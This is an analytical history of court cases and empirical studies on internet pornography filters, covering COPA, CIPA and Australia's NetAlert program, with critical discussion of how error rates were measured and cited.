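The Court had good reasons to be cautious about the law, and the scores were not essential to the result. In February 1999 the trial judge issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order blocking enforcement until a full trial. The case then spent five years on appeal, mostly over whether COPA could rely on local community standards to define harmful material. By 2004 the justices had to decide only whether the trial judge had abused his discretion, and they said they should leave the order in place even if the constitutional question was close.

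In the 1999 ruling, the trial judge wrote only that filters "may be at least as successful" as COPA, and found that "[n]o evidence was presented to the Court as to the percentage of time" that they blocked too much or too little. The Supreme Court quoted that finding, acknowledged the "serious gap in the evidence" and sent the case back for trial. Prosecutors had not yet brought any cases under COPA, so a delay would disrupt little.

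The problem is how the Court described the commission's work. The Court went beyond saying that the government had not proved its case and added that a government commission had "concluded just the opposite" of what the government needed to show. It later cited the commission as an example of what people had learned about filters since 1999. The Court gave the four scores without explaining that they were averages of personal ratings, so a reader would naturally assume that someone had run tests.

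No trial court had examined the commission's scores. The commission reported 20 months after the trial judge made his findings, so no lawyer in the case had questioned a commissioner under oath about what a score of 7 meant. The Court said that assuming without proof that filters were less effective would usurp the trial court's role as finder of fact. The same objection applies to accepting an untested report's conclusion that they were more effective. The justices may have treated the commission's view as a legislative fact, which they were free to consult outside the trial record, but they treated it as more certain than its origin justified.

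Summaries of the ruling stated the claim about filters more strongly than the Court had. The Court's opinion said that filters "may well be more effective" than COPA. The syllabus, a summary by the Court's staff that is not part of the opinion, refers to "Filtering's superiority to COPA." The Ethics and Public Policy Center's *What Congress Can Do to Restrict Children’s Access to Pornography* (2021) went further and said the Court struck the law down because filtering was more effective and less restrictive. The center wants Congress to try age verification again, and argues that nearly twenty years of experience have undermined the Court's premise because parents struggle to use and maintain filters. That is a reasonable challenge to the effectiveness claim, but the 2004 ruling was not a final decision to strike COPA down, and it left the government free to prove that filters worked less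 well.

A Senate bill in the 119th U.S. Congress also disputes the premise. It attributes to the Kaiser Family Foundation a finding that filters fail to block one in ten pornography sites that users seek out and one in three that they reach by accident. The commission never had underblocking rates like these, and without them it could not show that age checks did worse than filters. The bill's figures cannot by themselves show that age checks do better, because they cover only filters.

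### Justice Breyer's objections to filters

Justice Breyer, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice O'Connor, thought the majority should have compared filters alone with filters plus age checks. Filters were already on sale when Congress passed COPA, and children were still seeing pornography. The commissioners had rated methods in combination, so their ratings fit his comparison somewhat better than the majority's, though he did not mention the scores.

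The majority answered that Congress could do more to encourage filters. Breyer replied that this argument proved too much, because judges can always imagine a program that might work. The government could, he said, give every family a free computer with a filter installed and hire people to train the parents, which might be extremely effective. He did not think the Constitution required the government to disprove such "magic solutions."

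Breyer also listed four faults in the filters of the day:

- They let some pornography through. Software that relied on words could not tell an obscene picture without a caption from the Venus de Milo.
- They cost about $40, which not every family had. An adult ID cost its user less than $20 a year.
- They depended on parents who had the time and ability to enforce a choice. More than 28 million school-age children had both parents, or their only parent, in the workforce, and many would spend afternoons with friends whose parents might be more lenient.
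- They blocked a great deal of valuable material.

The second point is weaker than it looks, because two years of ID fees would cost about as much as the software, and because adults who wanted pornography would pay the fees, while parents would pay for the software. His third point is the strongest, because a filter on one family's computer doesn't protect a child at a friend's house, whereas a check on the website applies wherever the child goes online. But his figures describe working parents, and he had no data on how many of them used filters or how often their children saw pornography elsewhere.

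His first and last points concern underblocking and overblocking, but he gave no rate for either. He relied on testimony that the ACLU gave Congress in 1998 and on Justice Stevens, who had written in a library case a year earlier that filters had "fundamental defects." Stevens nevertheless voted with the majority in 2004, writing that filters would serve Congress's purpose as well or better "as far as the record reveals." The ACLU's examples of wrongly blocked sites included the Quakers' site and two others that Wallace had reported in 1997 from a single version of X-Stop. Those three examples can't establish how often filters made such mistakes seven years later.

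The ACLU's position had also shifted. In 1998 it told Congress that filtering software "does not effectively block the sites" it was meant to block. In court it represented the challengers, who argued mainly that filters could replace the law. The two positions are compatible if COPA would have been even less effective than filters, and under the Court's rule the challengers did not have to show this.

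Breyer closed by doubting that a trial would help. Neither side had offered to present better evidence, and he wrote that he did not understand what new evidence "might consist of." The Justice Department later hired a statistician to produce new evidence. His notes, *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering*, list the questions he set out to answer for the trial: how much pornography was on the internet, how often people came across it, how much of it filters blocked, and how much clean material they also blocked.

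## 2000 to 2012: library filters and the promise that they could be switched off

While the courts kept the Child Online Protection Act (COPA) on hold, Congress made filters a condition of federal internet subsidies for schools and libraries. The Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) became law on December 21, 2000. It applies to public libraries that accept the E-rate, a discount that saved libraries $58.5 million in the year to June 2002, or grants for internet access under the Library Services and Technology Act. A library that takes the money must run software that blocks obscene images and child pornography for everyone, and images harmful to minors when anyone under 17 is using the computer. Under the E-rate, the rule covers every internet-connected computer, including those only staff use. Staff "may disable" the filter for "bona fide research or other lawful purposes," although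 the E-rate allows this only for adults.

Library associations, patrons and website owners sued, and the two sides of the COPA litigation swapped arguments. The government now said that filters blocked the vast majority of pages in the categories they targeted, and the ACLU tried to show that they worked badly.

### A mandate without an accuracy standard

In *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), four U.S. Supreme Court justices wrote that Congress had learned that filters "could provide a reasonably effective way" to keep pornography off library computers. They cited congressional documents for this but gave no error rate. They did report that almost 17% of public libraries had filters on at least some terminals by 2000, and they cited David Burt's count of more than 2,000 incidents of patrons viewing pornography in libraries. That count supported the need for a working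 filter but didn't measure whether filters worked. Burt had been the Loudoun County board's expert in 1998, and *Internet Filters Screen Out Health Information* (Woznicki, 2002) reported that by December 2002 he was speaking for the filter maker N2H2.

The U.S. Congress defined the required software as "a specific technology that blocks or filters" access to the prohibited images. On its face, this definition set no minimum share of images that a filter had to catch, so one that caught only half would qualify. The act also required an agency of the Commerce Department to begin evaluating, within 18 months, whether filters met the needs of educational institutions. That deadline fell in June 2002, eight months after the first certifications from schools and libraries were due.

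Some commenters asked the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees the E-rate, to make libraries certify that their filters were effective. Others wanted libraries to report how often the software failed or blocked acceptable material. The FCC's *Federal-State Joint Board on Universal Service, Children's Internet Protection Act* (2001) rejected both proposals because the statute did not require them and they would burden schools and libraries. Most commenters had warned that no product could block everything CIPA covered. The commission replied that its proceeding was "not the forum to determine whether such measures are fully effective," and it presumed that Congress did not intend to penalize libraries that acted in good faith. It estimated that the certification it did require would take about a minute, and it expected to investigate one "rarely, if ever."

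The FCC's concern about the burden was reasonable, since a small-town library could hardly have measured a filter's error rates itself, but nobody else was required to measure them either.

### How filter companies built their lists

Three federal judges heard the case over eight days in 2002. Their opinion, which Becker (2002) wrote and Project Gutenberg republished as *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) Ruling*, covers four products: Cyber Patrol, N2H2's Bess, SmartFilter and Websense. Each compared the web address a patron requested with a secret list. The three companies whose representatives gave depositions had lists of 200,000 to 600,000 addresses.

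The companies found candidate pages by searching for keywords, following links, buying lists from others and studying their customers' logs. Search engines had indexed only about half of the pages they could in principle reach, and they searched text, not pictures. The companies could therefore miss a page of explicit photographs with no words, even though CIPA covers only images.

Software and human reviewers then sorted what the companies had found. One company queued 10,000 to 30,000 pages a day and said that people reviewed all but 2% or 3% of them. Each company employed between eight and a few dozen reviewers. Three dozen people sharing 10,000 pages over an eight-hour day would have less than two minutes per page. None of the companies taught its reviewers the legal definitions of obscenity or child pornography, so the companies' lists, like X-Stop's in Loudoun County, reflected the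 vendors' own categories.

Becker traced many of the errors to shortcuts. Companies often classified a whole website by its home page or a small part of the site. N2H2 put every page of the magazine Salon under "Sex, Profanity" because Salon ran a regular column about sex. Some companies blocked numeric addresses that thousands of unrelated sites might share. They also blocked services that translated pages or stored copies of them, since people could use these to get around the filter. After classifying a site, a company rarely looked at it again unless someone complained.

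### Edelman's half a million addresses

The plaintiffs' largest count of mistakes came from Benjamin Edelman, a Harvard student and systems administrator. He collected more than 500,000 web addresses, starting from sections of the Yahoo directory unrelated to sex, such as "Government," and adding sites that Google listed as similar. The plaintiffs' lawyers had him include some sites and leave out others. Between February and October 2001 he ran the addresses through all four products, set to block sexual content, and saved copies of the blocked pages. He found 6,777 addresses that at least one product blocked. The government tried to stop him from qualifying as an expert, according to Edelman's page *Expert Report and Appendices for Multnomah County Public Library*, but the judges believed his testimony.

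Joseph Janes, who taught library science, then had a team of reviewers judge a random sample of 699 sites from Edelman's list. They considered 474 of them (67.8%) suitable for a library and 165 of no value to one, and they could not find the other 60. This implies that the whole list contained between 4,403 and 4,783 suitable sites. The government objected that Janes's procedure favored finding errors, because two votes for a site were enough to class it as suitable, while a vote against it only sent it to a second round. Becker accepted some of this criticism but still concluded that at least a few thousand of the blocks were wrong by any standard. In one respect the test favored the filters, because a page can be useless to a library without being pornographic. The wrongly blocked sites included a Christian orphanage in Honduras, a guide to allergies and a fan page for the Toronto Maple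 Leafs.

Edelman published his results in October 2001 and repeated the test early the next year. Cyber Patrol had unblocked nearly 93% of the addresses it had blocked before, and his records showed that an employee of its maker had visited his site. The judges treated this as confirmation that the blocks were mistakes. N2H2 still blocked 55% of its share of the list, and Websense 76%.

These repairs helped users but spoiled the list as a test set. Peacefire's *Study of Average Error Rates for Censorware Programs* describes the same problem with N2H2. When Peacefire retested a list of .com domains, the errors among the first 1,000 had disappeared, while those from number 1,196 onward remained. Peacefire concluded that N2H2 had corrected only the domains in the published test, so the group used the next 1,000 instead.

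### Finnell's library logs

The government's best evidence came from Cory Finnell, a consultant who had spent more than a year developing a reporting tool for N2H2. He and three others took the addresses that filters had blocked in three public libraries and checked each site against the vendor's own category definitions.

| Library and filter | Period | Sites judged | Wrongly blocked | Share wrong (95% interval) |
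|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacoma, Cyber Patrol | August 2001 | 836 | 53 | 6.34% (4.69% to 7.99%) |
| Westerville, Websense | October 1–3, 2001 | 185 | 27 | 14.59% (9.51% to 19.68%) |
| Greenville, N2H2 | August 2–15, 2001 | 1,607 | 87 | 5.41% (4.33% to 6.55%) |

(Finnell's team examined 1,674 sites in Greenville, but the opinion gives verdicts for only 1,607.)

The last column is a share of blocked sites, like the 67% from Loudoun County, although the court called it the overblocking rate. The figures imply a precision of about 94% in Tacoma, 85% in Westerville and 95% in Greenville. The intervals are valid only if the logged period was typical of the library, which is doubtful for Westerville, where the log covered only three days.

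Becker accepted the figures only as minimum estimates. Patrons knew that the filters were on and may have avoided borderline sites. Finnell had kept no copies of the pages, so nobody could check his team's work. Under cross-examination, he admitted that several sites he had counted as correct blocks now held only harmless material, but he suggested that they had changed since his study. The vendors' categories were also much broader than CIPA's. For adults, CIPA requires libraries to block only obscenity and child pornography, so a filter that blocked lawful nudity was correct by Finnell's standard but still blocked constitutionally protected speech.

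The judges also objected, less convincingly, that Finnell counted each site once, however often patrons tried to open it. In Tacoma this reduced 2,812 blocked requests to 895 sites. Counting this way certainly understates how many times a filter wrongly blocked a patron, but it could raise or lower the percentage of blocks that were wrong, because patrons may also have tried repeatedly to reach the same pornography. David Biek, a Tacoma librarian, sampled 786 of the 3,733 individual blocks in his library in October 2000 and estimated that 2% were wrong by Cyber Patrol's definitions. That is lower than Finnell's figure for the same library and filter, though Biek had not kept his data either.

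To estimate underblocking, Finnell sampled sites that the filters had let through and found that they should have blocked one of 159 in Westerville (0.6%) and three of 254 in Greenville (1.2%). The judges rejected these figures because he had divided the misses by the number of permitted sites in his sample, not by the number of pornographic ones. Becker gave the example of 1,010 sites, ten of them pornographic, and a filter that misses two of the ten. Its underblocking rate is 20%, but Finnell's method would report 0.2%. In the same example, his method would report a rate of about 1% for a filter that blocked nothing, close to his figure for Greenville.

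Each side also offered a study, the government's by Chris Lemmons and the plaintiffs' by Chris Hunter. Both studies were based on lists of sites chosen through keyword searches. The judges gave them little weight because such lists resemble neither the web as a whole nor what library patrons look at.

Edelman's and Finnell's results are compatible. If about 4,600 of Edelman's 500,000 addresses were wrongly blocked, the four filters together blocked less than 1% of a collection that was almost entirely harmless. On a web of two billion pages, a rate like that would still block a great many, although no one can project the number exactly from a hand-built list. In a library, enough patrons looked for pornography that most of the sites a filter blocked did match its categories.

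On May 31, 2002, the judges struck down CIPA's library provisions. They found that each filtering product wrongly blocked at least tens of thousands of pages. They applied strict scrutiny because they treated library internet access as a public forum. The government therefore had to show that alternatives such as privacy screens and optional filters would be less effective. It lost on that point because nobody had measured how the alternatives compared with filters.

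### "He need only ask"

The Supreme Court reversed the decision on June 23, 2003, six to three, with no majority opinion. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for four justices, reasoned that a library that blocks pornography is choosing its collection, as it does when it buys books, so strict scrutiny did not apply and the government did not have to rule out alternatives. The four did not dispute that filters blocked innocent pages, but they considered any constitutional problem this raised to be "dispelled by the ease with which patrons may have the filtering software disabled." A patron who met a blocked site "need only ask a librarian."

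The U.S. Supreme Court opinion cites the transcript of the March 5, 2003 oral argument as the source of this assurance. Solicitor General Olson, representing the government, told the justices that a librarian "can" turn off the filter when a patron asks, without the patron having to explain why. He was describing what the statute allowed. Rehnquist also cited the trial court's finding that libraries could permanently unblock a site, which concerns what the software can do. Neither source has information on how often librarians switched filters off or how long patrons waited.

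Justice Kennedy's vote depended most directly on the assurance. If librarians would unblock material or disable the filter for adults "without significant delay," he wrote, "there is little to this case," and the government had represented that they would. He discounted the trial court's remark that unblocking "may take days" because it came from the opinion's preliminary statement and did not seem to be a specific finding. But in its findings of fact, the trial court also found that the libraries the government itself had put forward sometimes took between 24 hours and a week to decide whether to unblock a site.

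Nobody had systematically timed requests or counted the patrons who gave up. The trial record contained some figures from the government's libraries, which Becker took as a sign that patrons were reluctant to ask. Greenville had received 28 unblocking requests since August 2000, while Finnell found 87 wrongly blocked sites there in two weeks. Westerville had received fewer than ten requests since 1999, compared with 27 wrongly blocked sites in three days. Some patrons who reached a blocked site probably did not care enough to ask and clicked on something else. But one witness testified that as a young teenager she would not have asked a librarian to unblock material about gay and lesbian issues, and another testified that he would have been too embarrassed to ask for pages about his mother's breast surgery.

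Those requests were for single sites. Turning the whole filter off for an adult, as Olson described, was rarer still. A few of the government's libraries said a librarian could choose to let a patron use an unfiltered staff computer under supervision, but none said a librarian had to. The libraries usually judged adults' requests by whether the site was suitable for minors. Tacoma let patrons ask anonymously by e-mail and tried to answer within 24 hours, though some requests waited several days. These practices predate the ruling, and some libraries may have changed them afterward.

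Justice Breyer, the sixth vote, compared asking for the filter to be turned off with requesting a book from closed stacks. He also quoted the trial court's statement that filters were a "relatively cheap and effective" means to CIPA's goals. The trial court had written that they were an effective, "albeit imperfect," means of blocking what fell within the vendors' own categories. Librarians had told the court that filters were effective, but it had rejected Finnell's underblocking figures and so had no reliable rate to support that description.

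Justice Souter, joined by Justice Ginsburg, wrote that he would not have dissented if adults could get an unblocked terminal simply by asking. He did not think the statute guaranteed this, because under it a library "may" disable the filter but does not have to, and the reference to research or other lawful purposes suggests that some requests will be refused. The FCC had also declined in 2001 to tell libraries when to disable their filters, and left the decision to local communities. Justice Stevens, who dissented separately, added that patrons cannot easily tell whether a blocked page is worth asking for, because they cannot see it.

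### Tests after the trial

In late 2002, between the trial and the Supreme Court argument, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published Richardson, Resnick and colleagues' *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* The researchers searched for information on 24 health topics, such as birth control, and tested six filters at three levels of strictness, according to California Healthline's *Internet Filters Often Block Sexual Health Information, Study Finds*. Because they started from health searches rather than a list of blocked pages, they could estimate how much acceptable health material a filter stops, which was not possible with Finnell's logs.

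The study's sponsor, the Kaiser Family Foundation, concluded in *See No Evil* (2002) that the filters schools and libraries used most could block pornography effectively without seriously impeding health research, as long as nobody chose the most restrictive settings. Stricter settings blocked a substantial amount of health information but only slightly more pornography. This supports the government's claim that a filter can be useful in a library, but it also means that the burden on patrons depends heavily on a setting that neither CIPA nor the FCC regulated. Woznicki reported that Richardson suggested filter companies set up a single website where people could check whether a filter was blocking legitimate medical information, since the organizations that publish it usually do not know when it is blocked.

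The digital rights group EFF (2003) reported a much higher error rate in a study of school filters dated three days after the Supreme Court's decision. It tested nearly a million web pages and reported that N2H2's filter had misclassified 29 (85%) of a sample of 34 pages that the filter had coded as sexual. Finnell had found about 5% for the same company's filter in Greenville. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, since a sample of 34 gives a range of roughly 70% to 94%. The base rate is a more likely explanation, because library patrons went looking for pornography, while a broad sample of the web contains little of it. EFF's figures for a second filter are inconsistent, since it gives 87 of 93 pages as 78% instead of 94%.

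The justices had left room for a later challenge if libraries did not keep the promise. Kennedy, Breyer and Souter each noted that the Court was judging the statute as written and not the practice of any particular library. In 2006 a group of plaintiffs brought such a challenge, *Bradburn v. North Central Regional Library District*, in federal court in Washington State, over whether a library must turn off its filter when an adult asks. Resnick submitted a declaration with the study by Richardson and colleagues attached. The study could help a judge estimate how often adults would need to ask, but it had not examined how librarians responded when they did.

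## 2006 and 2007: filters are measured for a trial

In 2004, the Supreme Court ordered a trial on the Child Online Protection Act (COPA). For that trial, the Justice Department commissioned a study of how often filters fail. Philip Stark, a statistics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, designed the experiments and analyzed the results. Paul Mewett of the consulting firm CRA International led the team that looked at the web pages and ran the filters. Stark finished his main report on May 8, 2006, and two rebuttals by August 1, according to beSpacific's *DOJ Releases Expert's Report On Google Child Online Protection Act Case*.

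Earlier testers had mostly picked their pages by hand or taken them from library logs. Stark drew random samples from the search engines, so his error rates give some indication of how filters perform on web pages outside his test set.

### Three samples of the web

The Justice Department subpoenaed Google, AOL, MSN and Yahoo. Google refused to hand over a million web addresses and a million searches, citing trade secrets, as the Associated Press reported, and a judge narrowed the demand to addresses from its index. In *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering*, Stark describes what he drew from these and one other source:

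- Random indexed pages, from 50,000 addresses in Google's index and a million in MSN's. These are pages a search engine could return, whether or not anyone had ever looked at them.
- Random searches, meaning the top ten results for a sample of the 1.3 billion or so searches that people made on AOL, MSN and Yahoo in one week.
- Popular searches, meaning the top ten results for the 685 most common queries in the winter of 2005–2006, according to Wordtracker, a company that sells such lists.

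Mewett's team tried to open 68,150 pages, of which 63,105 worked. They labeled 1,382 as adult entertainment and 60,833 as clean, meaning the pages had no nudity and no reference to sex. The other 890 fell in between. Some of them showed genitals in an artistic or educational context, for example.

To measure overblocking, Stark sampled only the clean pages. His rates are easy to interpret, since a filter aimed at pornography should not block any clean page. But he did not test the pages that are hardest for filters to classify. Several of the plaintiffs published such pages, including Scarleteen, a sex education site for teenagers, and Condomania, a condom shop.

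The team tested eleven products at fifteen settings. The table gives the ranges Reed reported in his 2007 opinion. It also gives the base rate in each sample and the result for the median setting, both from Stark's figures.

| Sample | Pages that were explicit | Explicit pages blocked | Median setting | Clean pages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular searches | 14.1% | 87.4% to 98.7% | 96.6% | 2.9% to 32.8% |
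| Random searches | 1.7% | 56.6% to 93.8% | 79.6% | 0% to 20.7% |
| Random indexed pages | 1.1% | 39.8% to 91.4% | 81.7% (Google), 74.0% (MSN) | 0.4% to 23.6% |

### The sample mattered more than the expert

Every filter did fairly well on popular searches, where ten of the fifteen settings blocked at least 95% of explicit results. No setting reached 95% on either of the other samples. Norton's default setting blocked 90% of the explicit pages from popular searches but only 40% of those in Google's index.

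The opposing experts' estimates were much closer together than that. Lorrie Faith Cranor, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who testified for the plaintiffs, said that filters generally block about 95% of sexually explicit material. The median in the government's own study was slightly higher for popular searches. The ACLU argued in *Landmark Online Free Speech Trial Wraps Up on Monday, November 20* that the study supported the plaintiffs. Its lawyer Chris Hansen told the Associated Press that filters were "more than 90 percent effective, according to Stark." One of the fifteen settings reached that level on the random indexed pages.

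Filters probably do better on popular pages because their makers check those first. Reed found that filtering companies review lists of the most visited websites, which he considered the pages a child was most likely to reach. The popular searches therefore deserve some weight, but the random searches are a better guide to ordinary use because they include common queries in proportion to how often people typed them, as well as rare queries. The median setting missed about one explicit result in five in the random searches. Neither sample isolated searches by children, who may look for different things.

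Stark also reported an underblocking rate per search, which appears to count a search as a failure if the filter let through any explicit result. A page of ten results gives a filter several chances to fail. On random searches, this rate was 15.6% for AOL's filter and 65.6% for CyberPatrol's.

Some of the figures are based on a small number of pages. The Google sample contained only about 110 explicit pages, and AOL's filter missed about ten of them, so its true underblocking rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 16%. The gap between the best and worst filters is far too large to be due to chance. A strong filter blocked nearly all of the explicit pages that people found most often, while a weak one let through more than half of those on the wider web.

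### Twenty-three clean pages for every explicit one

AOL's filter, on a setting called Mature Teen, blocked more of the explicit pages than any other filter in all three samples. It also blocked about 23% of the clean pages in the indexes. Out of 100,000 random indexed pages, about 1,100 are explicit. A filter that blocks 91% of those and 23% of the other 98,900 would block 1,001 explicit pages and 22,747 clean ones.

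precision = 1,001 ÷ (1,001 + 22,747) ≈ 4%

About 96% of the pages the filter blocks are mistakes. Stark reached the same result when he estimated that it would block 22 or 23 clean pages for each explicit one. He put the ratio at 7.6 to one on random searches and about 1.1 to one on popular searches, so roughly 12% and 48% of the blocked pages would be explicit. The overblocking rate was nearly as high on popular searches as in the indexes, so the higher share of correct blocks on popular searches comes almost entirely from explicit pages being more common in the results.

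People don't browse the web by opening random pages from an index, so no family would have seen a filter that was wrong 96% of the time. A parent might still have preferred CyberSitter to AOL's filter. CyberSitter's default setting caught four to eight percentage points fewer of the explicit indexed pages, but wrongly blocked only about 4% of the clean ones.

Lawyers on both sides chose the measure of overblocking that suited them. Slashdot's *The DOJ's New Spin on Blocking Software*, an essay by a critic of filters who wrote about tests he had helped run at Peacefire, compares the arguments in the two cases. In the 2003 library case, the government told the Supreme Court that filters wrongly blocked perhaps one two-hundredth of 1% of the web. The challengers' lawyer answered that perhaps 25% or 50% of the sites on the block lists should not have been there, which could be true of the same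 filter.

In 2006 the two sides switched positions on filters. Cranor cited tests in which filters wrongly blocked an average of 4% of acceptable content, while a government lawyer told Reed that a filter had blocked a page for a marathon that raised money for breast cancer research. The essay conceded that Peacefire's own tests had concentrated on the share of blocked sites that were mistakes, the figure more damaging to filters.

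### Why Reed set the overblocking figures aside

Reed accepted the study's underblocking results but found its overblocking rates unreliable, because Mewett had sometimes counted a filter as wrong when it was working as its maker intended. AOL let parents choose an age range but not block sexual content alone, and its Mature Teen setting also blocked violent content. If the filter blocked a violent page with no sexual content, Mewett recorded an error.

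The objection is fair, but it can't account for most of the 23% unless about a fifth of all web pages are violent. It also doesn't obviously apply to every filter. MSN's Pornography setting blocked about 20% of the clean pages from Google's index and 10% of those from MSN's. Norton's custom setting blocked less than 1% of the clean pages from either index. Reed could have discounted the AOL figure and still used the study to identify the filters that overblock heavily.

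He also thought overblocking mattered less than underblocking in this case, because the law was meant to keep children away from explicit material. A parent who found a page wrongly blocked could add it to the filter's list of permitted sites. That works for an occasional mistake, but it works poorly for a filter that blocks a fifth of the clean results in popular searches, especially when the parent is at work and the child has homework to do. Unlike a library patron, though, a family can switch to another filter.

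### Where "about 95%" came from

Reed adopted Cranor's 95% figure as a finding of fact. He wrote that he accepted her testimony, citing sixteen lines of the transcript and no exhibit. Two pages later in that transcript, as Slashdot quotes it, she said that filters blocked an average of about 92% of objectionable content in the tests she had reviewed. Reed did not explain in his finding how she got from those tests to 95%.

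Reed also described several studies that reached similar conclusions. Testers for NetAlert and the Australian broadcasting regulator had found that AOL's filter blocked nearly all pornography and erotica on its strictest setting and about 90% on a setting for young teenagers. Consumer Reports had found that even the worst product it tried blocked 88%. He also cited the COPA Commission's report, which was not based on product tests, and Finnell's figures from the library case.

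Stark examined six of the sources Cranor relied on and classified none as a random sample. He called four of them convenience samples, meaning the testers used whatever pages were easy to find. For one of these, the company eTesting Labs searched Google for "free adult sex," which is likely to turn up the kind of page that filter companies list first. NetAlert used at most 30 web pages, and a filter that blocked all 30 could still have a true underblocking rate of nearly 10%.

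Stark's results are the best evidence that Cranor was roughly right about popular pages, even though he was working for the other side and had reason to look for faults. But her figure of 95% was too high for what filters "generally" block. In random searches, the median setting missed about four times as many explicit pages as that figure implies.

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns against pornography, presents the ruling on its website under the headline *ACLU v Gonzales – 2007 – filters 95% effective and don't block health sites*, which gives the number without its context.

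### A law that nobody had enforced

Reed still had to compare the filters with COPA, but the law's effectiveness could not be measured because prosecutors had never used it. Reed called this "the first hurdle" for the government, which had not shown how effective the law would be. He instead considered which websites the law covered. It did not apply to foreign websites, which he found made up about half of all sexually explicit websites.

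That share also depends on the sample. Roughly half of the explicit pages in the two indexes came from abroad, but only about 12% of the explicit search results did. Reed judged the law on the indexes, which were less favorable to it, and dismissed the search results as irrelevant here because the indexes gave a fuller picture of the web. For filters, he reported results from all three samples but emphasized the most favorable ones, the scores of "nearly 99 percent" on popular content.

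A fairer comparison uses the same sample for filters and COPA. The second column below shows the most COPA could have achieved if every American website had obeyed it and no minor had got past an age check.

| Sample | Explicit pages from U.S. sites | Blocked by the median setting | Settings that beat the U.S. share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular searches | 87.4% | 96.6% | 14 of 15 |
| Random searches | 88.4% | 79.6% | 4 of 15 |
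| Google index | 44.2% | 81.7% | 13 of 15 |
| MSN index | 56.7% | 74.0% | 10 of 15 |

Most filters did worse than this imaginary law on random searches and better elsewhere. The real law would have been much less effective than the imaginary one. The government's own expert conceded that payment cards cannot verify age. He estimated that 22% of minors aged 12 to 17 could use one, not counting some prepaid cards, and the plaintiffs put the share of all minors at about half. Enforcement also looked doubtful, since the Justice Department had brought fewer than 20 prosecutions purely for adult obscenity from 2000 to 2005 and had warned Congress in 1998 that COPA might divert prosecutors from more important work. Reed's conclusion that filters would do better than the law therefore holds up, at least for a family that installs a good one.

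Both sides' evidence about foreign websites had problems. Stark found that a database belonging to Matthew Zook, the plaintiffs' geography expert, listed aol.com, yahoo.com and the entire com.au domain as pornography sites. Stark also estimated that about 90% of the nominally free foreign pages had commercial ties to the United States. Those ties might have given prosecutors someone they could prosecute, but Reed held that Congress had not extended the statute to websites hosted or registered abroad.

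### Getting around a filter

Reed found that children would have difficulty disabling or avoiding a filter. Parents could lock the settings with a password, and some products cut off the internet when they detected tampering. He also found that using a proxy, another computer that fetches pages on the user's behalf, could not defeat a filter that analyzes each page as it loads.

Reed cited four witnesses and two exhibits for these findings. Cranor and Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, were the plaintiffs' experts. Reed relied on the other two elsewhere in the opinion for descriptions of how commercial filters worked. All four had good reason to know what protections the products contained, and their account of how these worked is believable. But Reed cited no test in which teenagers tried to get past the protections, so "difficult" was an expert prediction without a measured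 success rate.

Reed had been more cautious in 1999, when he wrote that a "computer-savvy minor with some patience" might defeat the software. Garre, Katsas and colleagues (2008) quoted that remark in *Mukasey v. ACLU*, the government's later petition to the Supreme Court, along with his observation that a filter does nothing on a computer where nobody has installed it. The problem of uninstalled filters was growing by 2007. Reed found that children could view some internet content on phones and game consoles, and that the only content filters American mobile carriers used were "walled gardens," which allow only approved sites.

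The trial produced no measurement of whether children with filters saw less pornography. The ACLU reported that Clover Taylor, a high school librarian in Crozet, Virginia, testified that she understood from colleagues that inappropriate images on students' computers had fallen to "near zero" after the school installed a filter. A drop that large would be hard to miss, but she had no counts from before and after. Students also use school computers in a supervised room, unlike a laptop in a bedroom.

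### Belts and suspenders

The government appealed, and on July 22 the federal appeals court affirmed the ruling in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Mukasey*, an opinion by Greenberg (2008). The judges upheld Reed's findings about filters, according to Stanford CIS (2008). Davis Wright Tremaine's *3rd Circuit Invalidates Child Online Protection Act* (2008) quotes their comparison of filters to a belt and COPA to suspenders. They reasoned that the government cannot prosecute people for going without suspenders if the belt works at least as well.

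In 2004 Justice Breyer wanted to compare filters alone with filters plus the law, roughly because a second safeguard can help when the first fails. Stark had collected the data for that comparison, because he recorded how many of the explicit pages that each filter missed came from American sites. On random searches, a perfectly effective age-check law would have stopped a further 3.5% of all explicit results for a family with AOL's filter, and a further 37% for a family with Norton's custom setting. Reed did not mention these figures, and under the Supreme Court's test he did not need to, since the law failed if filters alone did at least as well.

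In the government's petition to the Supreme Court, Garre and colleagues complained that Reed had found filters effective and easy to use without addressing how many parents with internet connections did not use them. His evidence about parents came largely from people who had already chosen a filter. In a study done for AOL, for example, 85% of parents were highly satisfied with AOL's controls. Reed answered that the government could promote filters by training parents, subsidizing the software or requiring internet providers to offer it, but he had no measurement of how many more families would then use one.

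The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on January 21, 2009, according to Media Coalition's *ACLU v. Mukasey*. COPA never took effect.

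## 2007 to 2018: home and network filters in Australia and Britain

Reed had no figures on how many families would use filters if a government promoted them, but Australia soon provided some. On August 10, 2007, Prime Minister John Howard and his communications minister, Helen Coonan, offered every family a free filter for the home computer as part of NetAlert, an A$189 million online safety program. The government also set up a helpline for parents. It sent a booklet to every household in the country, Gilmore (2008) reported in *Web porn software filter a dud*.

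In PM Transcripts' *Joint Doorstop Interview with Senator the Hon Helen Coonan, National Library, Canberra* (2007), a reporter asked Howard whether parents could now close the bedroom door with total confidence. Howard replied that they could be "overwhelmingly more confident." He said that no one could promise 100% protection, but that this was "as near as modern technology will enable." Coonan said that the filters had gone through independent testing. Neither gave an error rate.

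### Thirty minutes and 29,000 filters

The government released the filters on a Tuesday. By Saturday, Tom Wood, a 16-year-old Melbourne schoolboy, had told newspapers that he got past one in about 30 minutes, according to the Sydney Morning Herald's *Teenager cracks govt's $84m porn filter* (2007). His method turned the filter off but left its icon on the screen, so parents would think it was still running.

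According to iTnews' *Coonan says 'better to have filtering than not' after teen hack*, Coonan replied that releasing a filter was bound to challenge teenagers to beat it, and that most hacking happened when children got hold of a parent's administrator password. Two weeks later, Desmond (2007) reported in *Fed* that she said checks had found no hack at all. Both accounts could be true if Wood had administrator rights, which often let a user switch software off without breaking it. One boy's success doesn't show how many teenagers could do the same. But Reed had found earlier that year, relying on experts, that children would have difficulty disabling a filter, and once a teenager publishes a working method, others can use it without spending half an hour finding one.

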